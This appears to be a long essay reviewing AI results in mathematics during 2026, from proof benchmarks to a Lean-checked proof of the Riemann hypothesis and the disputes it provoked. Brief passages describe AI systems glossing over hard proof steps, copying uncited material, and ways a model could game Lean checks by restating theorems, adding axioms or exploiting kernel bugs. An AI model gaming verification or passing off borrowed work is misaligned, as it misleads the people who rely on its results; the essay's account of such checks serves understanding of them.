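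Scientific American concluded from the results that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians" and stressed that no model came close to solving all ten problems. That was an odd standard, since few mathematicians could prove ten lemmas from so many specialties in a week. The conclusion was also a forecast, which requires some idea of how fast the models are improving. OpenAI researcher James Lee had reported that the model, which was still in training, could solve two of the problems at the start and at least three more as training continued.

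The organizers tightened the rules for a second batch of problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 experts referee the answers without knowing which system had written them. They had first tried the ten problems on several public models with a half-hour limit, and those models solved none. The four systems solved seven between them. One proof, about equations involving randomness, impressed the referees with its new approach, but no system made substantial progress on the geometry problem.

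The referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in detail but hurried over the hard ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Earlier models had done the same on the 2025 US olympiad. The referees also complained that several solutions to one problem borrowed material, including labels, from a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, without citing the paper. The organizers wrote that they would have flagged a human for plagiarism for doing the same.

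Cost was less of a problem than critics of o3 might have expected. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of nine problems for about $12 each. The ProofCouncil system, which is more elaborate and built around public models, solved six but cost more.

In October a third batch, on new problems, produced higher scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil nine, while three other systems solved four, three and none. Marks now ran from −1 to 1, so a system could score higher by declining a problem than by submitting a wrong proof. The system that solved three problems declined five others, behavior that Davis and Marcus had asked for in 2025.

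### The unit-distance conjecture

If a large number of points are arranged on a sheet of paper in a grid with well-chosen spacing, many pairs of them are exactly one inch apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of the same number of points gives many more such pairs. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do, and that their advantage over the grid keeps growing as the number of points increases.

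Under the January objection, AI should have failed on this problem because experts had written many papers about it. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, he would have recommended it without hesitation. Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

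The next day, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what the result had cost, how the model did on other tests, or how many prompts had failed. "We have a numerator but not a denominator," he wrote. He and Davis had published both numbers for their own GPT-3 tests.

Nobody finds a valid disproof of a famous conjecture by guessing, the way a student can pass a multiple-choice exam, so one success shows that the model can disprove one, even if it failed on a thousand other problems. Predicting whether it will solve the next problem, or how much that will cost, also requires the missing number of failures.

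Marcus also quoted an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who pointed to Bloom's explanation that most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it, while the model kept following paths that a person might have dismissed. Newport compared such tools to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings, and thought OpenAI was showing off in mathematics because language models suit it. He argued that if the model were more generally brilliant, OpenAI would have shown it doing something that makes money.

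Newport was right that success in mathematics need not carry over to work whose results are harder to check. His argument from money is weaker, because a company may choose a famous mathematical problem for the ease with which outsiders can verify the answer, whatever else its model can do. In his remarks on the proof, Bloom wrote that the coming months and years would "no doubt" bring similar successes in many other areas of mathematics.

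### The Jacobian conjecture and OpenAI's ten results

Alberto (2026), a blogger who followed the year's results, reports that on 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a roughly 50-year-old question about networks. The user had told it to work on the problem for at least eight hours, but it finished in one.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said Claude Fable 5 had found it. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. For example, one rule sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever the determinant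 is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo the first.

Claude's rule has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Checking this takes only algebra. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that people could see the answer was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story," meaning an explanation of why the conjecture fails. Tao tried to work out such an explanation and thought it highly unlikely that the model had found the rule by brute force.

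Mathew's wish for an explanation is a reason to keep working on the problem, and it is consistent with calling the conjecture false. Asking for an explanation is moving the goalposts only if someone who had asked for a counterexample now says that one without an explanation doesn't count.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, three of them on Erdős problems. Another was a proof that a "non-sofic" group exists, meaning a system of symmetries that no finite system can imitate closely. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. He also said, without giving a number, that the company had tried other major problems "without success . . . (yet)".

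### Counting the failures

Tao made the same complaint as Marcus in a July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes this line and presents a benchmark meant to fix the problem. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 to spend and no human help.

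GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run, including failed attempts, cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. OpenAI had estimated that its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, using the prices of an older model. Astra's prices were about twice as high, which raises the estimate to about $400 per result. The difference between $400 and $10,000 shows how much leaving out failed attempts can understate the cost of a result, though Bloom had also picked unusually hard problems, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean.

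With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more conjectures. One was Erdős problem 1, from 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Doubling produces one such set, 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also form one, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that, however large the set, its largest number would always be at least some fixed fraction of the largest number in the doubling set of the same size. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

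Astra solved two of the five conjectures on every attempt and failed in all 172 further attempts at 56 of the others. Success therefore depended much more on the problem than on chance.

In May another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The rest included variants and parts of larger questions.

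### What Lean settles

OpenAI published a Lean certificate with each of its August results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). To produce a certificate, somebody writes the theorem in Lean's language, the model supplies a proof, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July that models could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because they bridged gaps with plausible filler. Lean rejects such filler, but it doesn't make a model better at finding the missing steps.

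A model can still try to cheat by proving a theorem that only looks like the right one, redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or assuming the answer as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a checker called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if the theorem and its definitions match a trusted copy exactly and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who doubts a proof that passes has to doubt Comparator, the sandbox it runs in or Lean's kernel.

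But Lean can't check whether the trusted copy states the question mathematicians meant to ask. If someone had written the misread questions behind DeepMind's 50 pointless answers in Lean, correct proofs of them would have passed. This is why Bloom reviewed the machine-written statements in his benchmark himself. A certificate also doesn't record whose ideas the proof uses or how many attempts came before it.

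Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is important. Bloom's list could help settle part of that argument because he recorded how important he thought the problems were before Astra solved any of them. He therefore couldn't have exaggerated the importance of the two it solved to make the result look better, and critics can't easily dismiss them as trivial.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026), written with a co-author in late August, makes a more ambitious version of the complaint. It argues that AI's results were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques, and that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory. It adds that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to refute the unit-distance conjecture would probably have succeeded. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, and nobody had refuted the conjecture in 80 years.

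The main point was accurate, and Brown had conceded much the same for OpenAI. But "known techniques" can cover almost anything, since human proofs also draw on earlier ones, and even Adamczewski and Bloom say experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A critic who relies on this distinction should say in advance what would count as a new theory. Schneier and his co-author expected AI to acquire this kind of creativity, probably "sooner rather than later". Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, went further in Plus Magazine's *ICM 2026 postcard Philadelphia* (2026), suggesting that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions.

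### Whether the Riemann hypothesis was any closer in August

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, whose positions describe how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2%.

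Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going. It then directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found the new bound by combining several earlier papers. Anthropic disclosed the failed ideas, credited the papers by name and said that it did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

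Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* opened by saying that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, praised the result but said there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because zeros off the line could exist and still make up 0% of the total. In the same way, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but their share of the whole numbers shrinks to 0% as the numbers get larger.

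Three months later an AI system proved the hypothesis. That doesn't make Maynard's judgment unreasonable, because he was talking about a particular method, and Anthropic agreed with him even though it had reason to be optimistic. Claude had also just tried and failed to prove the hypothesis itself. Nobody could have shown in August that a proof was three months away. The proof came sooner than even Alberto had imagined when he wrote, after the August batch, of a successor to Astra solving the problem "next year".

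The article's opening sentence claimed more than Maynard did, and "no closer by this route" would have been accurate. A problem can get closer to being solved because someone finds a promising route or because a more capable solver comes along. Maynard ruled out the first, but the article itself contained new evidence for the second. It quoted him saying that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. Andrew Sutherland also told the magazine that AI could now do interesting research and not just solve the problems people gave it. A reader who took this evidence seriously should have thought an early proof somewhat more likely than before, though still unlikely.

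### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a proof, certified in Lean, that such a flow can blow up.

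The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had concentrated on the term in the equations for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most experts leave this term out because they assume it makes no difference, but the prize problem includes it. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that the problem is therefore solved as written, but that some mathematicians may call the solution a loophole.

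A mathematician can fairly say that the version without the force is the one she cares about and that it is still open. Experts were stating the problem without the force long before OpenAI's result, so she passes the prior-record test. But if she says that the prize problem is unsolved, she is replacing a published standard with a stricter one. She would also have to explain why using the force was an acceptable approach while people were pursuing it.

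The argument about credit was more bitter. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been following the same approach using language models, and in August they had proved a blow-up for the simpler equations of a frictionless fluid. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned its model toward the force term only after hearing about this. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced the company. He said that OpenAI had not prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs, and that its model had solved the frictionless case independently by different means. He agreed that the full proof followed a method similar to theirs.

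If Buckmaster was right, people gave the model a valuable hint about where to look, and the result is weaker evidence of what AI can find by itself. The model still had to get from the frictionless case to the full equations. Buckmaster had reason to belittle the achievement, but he compared it to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and said the models' new abilities were a far bigger story than his complaint.

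In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao worried that even a rumor about a mathematician's research could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

On 6 October, OpenAI published algorithms that multiply large *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Most experts had believed this was impossible. On 26 October, it released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.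 Referees had made the same complaint about far easier problems in June, so nobody invented it to play down the larger results.

### Quiet and open changes of mind

Scientific American's coverage of AI in mathematics changed a great deal during the year. In February the magazine said AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In June its report on the second batch of First Proof called language models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants. In September it said the field would never be the same. The September article did not revisit the February forecast or say what had been wrong with it. The magazine has many writers, so the shift does not necessarily mean that any of them changed their minds.

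Bloom was more open, giving both his earlier standard and the results that met it. In the paper on his benchmark, he recalled criticizing the use of his website to measure AI progress, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. He then named three exceptions, including the unit-distance conjecture, and called their solution "a watershed moment".

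Dwarkesh Patel, who had hosted Chollet's explanation of ARC on his podcast in 2024, announced a larger change of view on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

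Patel states the old view, the new one and the reason for the change, and gives dates by which the new forecast could fail. But the forecast goes further than the evidence supports. Computers can check proofs but not most of the work experts do in other fields, so progress in mathematics is better evidence about AI research, where programs can test many ideas, than about AI progress in every field by 2030. Patel published the forecast a week before the Riemann proof, so it was not a reaction to that result.

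## Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, just as they use the zeta function to study the primes as a whole. He released it as a short letter and about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper that a mathematician could read. Within a day many computers had confirmed the proof, but nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it in full.

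The hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes there are below any number *n*, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √*n*. Below 10¹⁶, for example, there are about 279 trillion primes, and the estimate can be off by at most a couple of hundred million.

### How people checked the proof

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Kevin Buzzard had posted the checkers' standard, four questions to ask about any Lean proof, eight days before the release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, answers those questions and certifies the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics.

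| Buzzard's question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical |
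| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Several separately written checkers accepted the proof |

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the Riemann hypothesis proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files couldn't interfere.

Mathematicians also ran their own checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs a complete compile of all 175,187 files on the day of the release. An independent checker, nanoda, checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate run at the University of Waterloo that finished on 21 November with no errors and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

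A much shorter version, in lsernau's *grh-lean* repository, followed on 25 November. At 76,000 lines, it is less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein also checked it.

Before most of these results were in, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave a careful skeptic's reasons to doubt the proof but bet that it was correct. He wrote that bugs in Lean's kernel had previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs, but he saw no sign of that here. People had retracted several AI results by then, but none with a Lean certificate.

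### Forecasts before the proof

Just before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a proof around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters on the site don't keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

Claude's own forecast was worse. Given a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A date of 2035 would imply a little under 1% for any 40 days if the chance were the same every day, well over ten times Claude's figure. When Claude reviewed its errors, the biggest was that it had not treated the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist. According to the timeline in Alpöge's letter, he and Claude had proved the generalized hypothesis by 16 November, four days before the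 public heard of it.

Aaronson recalls that at dinner on 19 November, somebody guessed that an AI proof was several years off, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. He told this story after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of what he thought beforehand, but the reason for his reply was already public. An AI had recently proved that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function lies more than 3/8 from the critical line, which mathematicians had long sought to prove. Scientific American had said in August that the problem was no closer to being solved, but by the time of the dinner that was out of date.

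### Marcus on human guidance

Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published on 22 November, but argues that many people have misread it. Some of his objections held up for less than a week, while others are as strong now as when he made them.

He began by rightly correcting the many people on social media who seemed to think AI had proved the hypothesis alone. In the letter, Alpöge describes steering the work with Claude toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and then finding the matching situation for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument links many copies of a standard construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested using about √*X* links to study the primes up to *X*, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge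 thought this line would astonish other mathematicians.

Marcus's summary, that a brilliant mathematician "drove" the process, fits the early work better than the end. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it on its own. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes the failed attempt in August, when the person giving the instructions was not a mathematician. But that was three months earlier, and one successful collaboration can't show what either partner would have managed alone. To find out, someone would have to give the same model a comparable problem with no guide.

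Marcus added that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a human guide. But human mathematicians work together constantly, and nobody concludes from a joint paper that one of them lacks general intelligence. The need for guidance does show that Claude didn't do the whole job itself, which is a good reason not to call it a complete research mathematician.

### Marcus on Lean, length and Deep Blue

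Marcus's best objection concerns the tools, and nothing that happened in the following days weakened it. He calls Lean a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", which is slightly inaccurate, since Lean mainly checks arguments that somebody else has to supply. But Alpöge and Claude did depend on it, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that a large community had written over several years. Medicine has no such library, and no program can confirm that a treatment plan is correct the way Lean confirms a proof.

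Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from Marcus but described the reach of the methods in almost the same way, expecting them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". They disagree about which fields that includes and how much the limit matters. Marcus named biology, business and robotics as fields where a mathematical library is of little use. Yudkowsky thought that making AI better at making AI was testable. He has a point, because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model. But the experiments take time and computing power, and a higher test score may not mean a better model, whereas a valid Lean proof needs no further trial.

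The complaint about the proof's length no longer held by the end of the week. Marcus wrote that the proof was 250,000 pages, "hardly elegant", and perhaps not very useful or innovative. The figure came from Alpöge. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), reports that he apologized on 24 November and said it had been a joke he'd expected mathematicians to get. Marcus can hardly be blamed for taking it literally, since nearly everybody did. But he had less excuse for treating a first version as final, because Alpöge had predicted in the letter that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and the 76,000-line proof appeared five days later.

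Marcus had also not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof, but several people had described some by then. The letter mentions simple new ideas from Fourier analysis, the Lean and Mathlib statement looks forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof", and Torres notes that two number theorists had already discussed with Scientific American what those ideas might lead to. Marcus has more support for doubting the proof's usefulness. Aaronson thought the earlier 3/8 result already gave most of what the full hypothesis implies for number theory. That would make the new proof less useful than its fame suggests, but the argument is awkward for Marcus because AI also proved the earlier result.

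Marcus then made a comparison with Deep Blue, which he called an amazing use of brute force "in a special-purpose way". "Special-purpose" describes Lean and Mathlib well but fits Claude poorly, since Claude is a general language model that people also use to write letters and programs. "Brute force" doesn't match Alpöge's account either, in which Claude proposed the right idea at the right moment, although Alpöge works for Anthropic and was plainly being generous.

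As a forecast, Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue will have been right if the methods Alpöge and Claude used turn out to be as little use elsewhere as Deep Blue's search was. There are already signs of wider use within mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. It is still unclear whether the forecast will hold outside mathematics, and Marcus named no date or field that would settle it.

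He also took comfort from the stock market, writing that the news came just after it closed on Friday and that Anthropic's price hardly moved in after-hours trading. But Sutherland had finished compiling the proof by 16:43 UTC, or 11:43 a.m. in New York, so traders had more than four hours to react before the close. Even if he had the timing right, the price would be better evidence of Anthropic's expected profits than of what its model can do.

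### What Marcus predicted in 2024

Marcus wrote that verifiable methods had helped mathematics more than other fields, "exactly as I predicted in 2024", and linked to a post from the day of OpenAI's o3 demonstration that December. In a longer post the next day, *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, he observed that nearly everything OpenAI showed was mathematics, coding or puzzles, and doubted that o3 would be reliable on open-ended problems. That supports his claim to have predicted that mathematics would benefit more.

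But the essay gives a different reason and doesn't mention verification. In December 2024 he thought o3 might work on problems that were "somewhat predictable", because its makers could produce huge numbers of synthetic practice problems like them, but not on other problems. The two explanations overlap, since a company can make practice problems most easily when a computer can mark the answers. But nobody could have drilled a model on thousands of questions similar to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, so the 2024 explanation gives little reason to expect success there. The verification explanation gives more reason, because Lean can check an argument however unfamiliar it is.

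Based on the essay, he deserves credit for the general pattern but not for the word "exactly". He would pass the prior-record test more convincingly if he said he had expected mathematics to lead but now thinks verification explains its lead better than synthetic data does.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof". They write that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true and could share them with others. A reader could then follow the argument and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They accept that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the ideal, but they think the large number of AI-written ones may lead people to reconsider what they want from a proof.

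They didn't change their standard for proof after the fact, although their publisher's phrase "radical new definition" makes it sound as if they did. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases, and critics complained that no person could survey the result. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, discussed that dispute in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. De Toffoli was on record well before the Riemann proof, having argued in a 2021 article, *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, for a notion of proof suited to human beings that can't be reduced to deduction from axioms.

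The title of De Toffoli and Duede's article calls the Riemann proof an "empty triumph", but the same history counts against that description. Mathematicians came to treat the four-color theorem as a theorem. Thurston asked for understanding in addition to knowledge, and didn't suggest that the knowledge was worthless. De Toffoli and Duede themselves explain that, on the standard view, an ordinary proof establishes its conclusion because somebody could in principle turn it into a formal one. On that view, Alpöge and Claude have delivered the guarantee before the explanation. Mathematicians are entitled to dislike that unusual order, but they already have half of what they want from a proof.

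Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a different proof of the hypothesis, written by a human for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and Masullo said it was far from ready. The draft is much easier to share and discuss than 17 million lines of Lean, but so far it hasn't established that the hypothesis is true.

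Much of the quarrel disappears if people use separate words for a proof, which people can comprehend, and a certificate, which a machine can verify. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) relays this distinction. Anyone who uses it can say that the Riemann hypothesis is certainly true and that mathematicians don't yet have a full proof of it. That isn't moving the goalposts as long as the speaker admits the first part.

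Mathematicians began explaining the proof immediately. By 21 November Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three companies' AI models, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen simpler statements without proving any of them outright. Those thirteen statements show roughly how much people still have to take from the Lean code. Aaronson expects understanding the proof to take years, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". People will still have to read the guides, but the work may go faster than he expects if AI models keep writing them.

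### The Association for Human Mathematics

The Association for Human Mathematics responded more harshly on the day of the release. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that no human being could reasonably claim to understand the proof document or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could "confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct".

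The remark about understanding was fair, but the one about certainty held the proof to a standard that no other proof meets. Human referees miss mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, and mathematicians still rely on papers that only a handful of people have read. By the next day, this proof had survived more checking than most published theorems do. If the association would accept a long human proof on the word of two referees, its demand for full certainty here fails the symmetry test.

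The association also complained that the announcement "fails to advance mathematical understanding" in the way that a century of work on the hypothesis had. Nobody could have known that on the first day, though the association might have said that the proof hadn't done so yet.

Most of the statement is about AI companies. The association fears that they are gaining power over science, wants democratic oversight of them, and says that they use famous problems as publicity for the superintelligence they hope to build. These concerns would be just as serious if Claude had written an elegant ten-page proof, and they would remain if the proof had been flawed. They aren't an attempt to play down the result, and if anything they depend on its being real, because a company whose model can't do important mathematics has less power to worry about.

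### The false debunking

Other people denied that anyone could check the proof. On 22 November the astrophysicist and science communicator Angela Collier posted a parody of Alpöge's announcement that included the line "It's 250,000 pages so you cannot check it." As sunshowers points out, the joke depends on this claim, which is false.

Nobody has to read a 250,000-page document to check a Lean proof, because a program can confirm that each step follows the rules without understanding the mathematics. A longer proof takes more time to check but no more insight. Different people wrote several checkers in different languages, so a false proof that passes one because of a bug is unlikely to pass them all.

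Meanwhile a supposed debunking was spreading on X. Its author claimed on the day of the release to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and on 23 November, two days after the certification, announced that the code did not prove the hypothesis. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal 2026) lists four accounts, with about 867,000 followers in total, that reposted one of the claims. One belonged to the Zentrum für Politische Schönheit, a German group of activist artists. The betting site Polymarket also mentioned the claim, which may have moved prices a little.

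Singal also reports that Marcus sided with the author and helped spread the claims. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's essay of 22 November, which treats the proof as genuine and argues about what it means.

The checks had already ruled out the claim, since they included comparing Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement. Debunking the proof would require showing that Mathlib states the hypothesis wrongly, that the proof contains an extra assumption, or that all the checkers share a bug. Any of these would be a major discovery, and a reader who couldn't judge the mathematics could still have asked which one the author had made.

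The people who shared the post passed on a mathematical claim that suited them, as Kevin Weil did in October 2025. Unlike Weil, they did not withdraw it.

### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Yudkowsky claims that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI more often than any other problem. That claim needs dated examples, and his post gives none. People did treat the problem as a major challenge. David Hilbert said that if he woke after a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved it, but he wasn't thinking about AI. Daniel Litt chose it in 2025 as his example of something not clearly on the horizon for AI, but he was talking about difficulty, not danger. Yudkowsky may be remembering real warnings, but his memory isn't enough to settle the matter, because Tetlock found that experts remembered their own forecasts as better than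 they were.

He makes a stronger argument in the same post. With earlier results, he writes, a skeptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is much harder to say about the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had put it at the top of their list long before any AI could attempt it. This argument depends only on the problem's fame, so it works even if nobody had called the problem a warning.

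Yudkowsky compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade, using a process that might go further. The analogy assumes what he needs to show, because engineers know that equipment that enriches uranium to 15% can take it to 90%, but nobody knows whether the methods behind a checked proof will carry over to AI research. He also said the threat might arrive in the "unpredictably immediate future", so there is no date after which a reader could conclude that he was wrong.

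### Move 37 and the market on P versus NP

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to the 2016 move that startled experts and helped AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a champion. Yates thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavor. However, AlphaGo chose its move without help, while the proof began with a mathematician's plan. The proof therefore shows that mathematicians and AI together can do what mathematicians alone had failed to do since 1859, but it can't show that AI has overtaken mathematicians.

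Gamblers reacted even more strongly. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The writer Patrick McKenzie noticed that the chance of somebody resolving it before 2028 had risen on prediction markets from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction.

To justify a rise in the price from 5% to 50%, the week's news would have to be 19 times as likely if someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by now had a 10% chance in the first case and a 1% chance in the second, it would justify a rise only to about 34%. Other mathematical news that week may have caused some of the rise.

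Mowshowitz criticized the jump more than the new price. He thought the original 5% was too low and had no strong opinion about the price for 2028. If traders had started at 15%, the same evidence would have taken them to about 64%, and a price just above 50% would look low. Part of what seems like an overreaction to the proof may be a late correction of a price few people had been watching.

Mowshowitz was more confident that the market was wrong about the near term. It gave a 16% chance of a verified solution in the 37 days left of 2026. If a 50% chance were spread evenly over the time until 2028, those 37 days would get only about 6%. Traders could defend the higher number by supposing that somebody already had an unannounced solution, as had been true of the Riemann hypothesis for four days in November. Mowshowitz still thought 16% was too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were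 too low.

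## Bets and criteria fixed in advance

The traders who bet on P versus NP in November 2026 were mostly betting against strangers. Since 2021, several people who disagree publicly about AI have also staked money or credibility against one another by name, with terms written down years before the result. That should make it hard to change the criteria afterward, because anyone can compare the terms with what happened. So far, written terms have settled who won much more reliably than what the win meant.

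### Alexander's bet on image generators

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relations. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix it. A reader named Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

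Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the two would try five prompts on the best image model available:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
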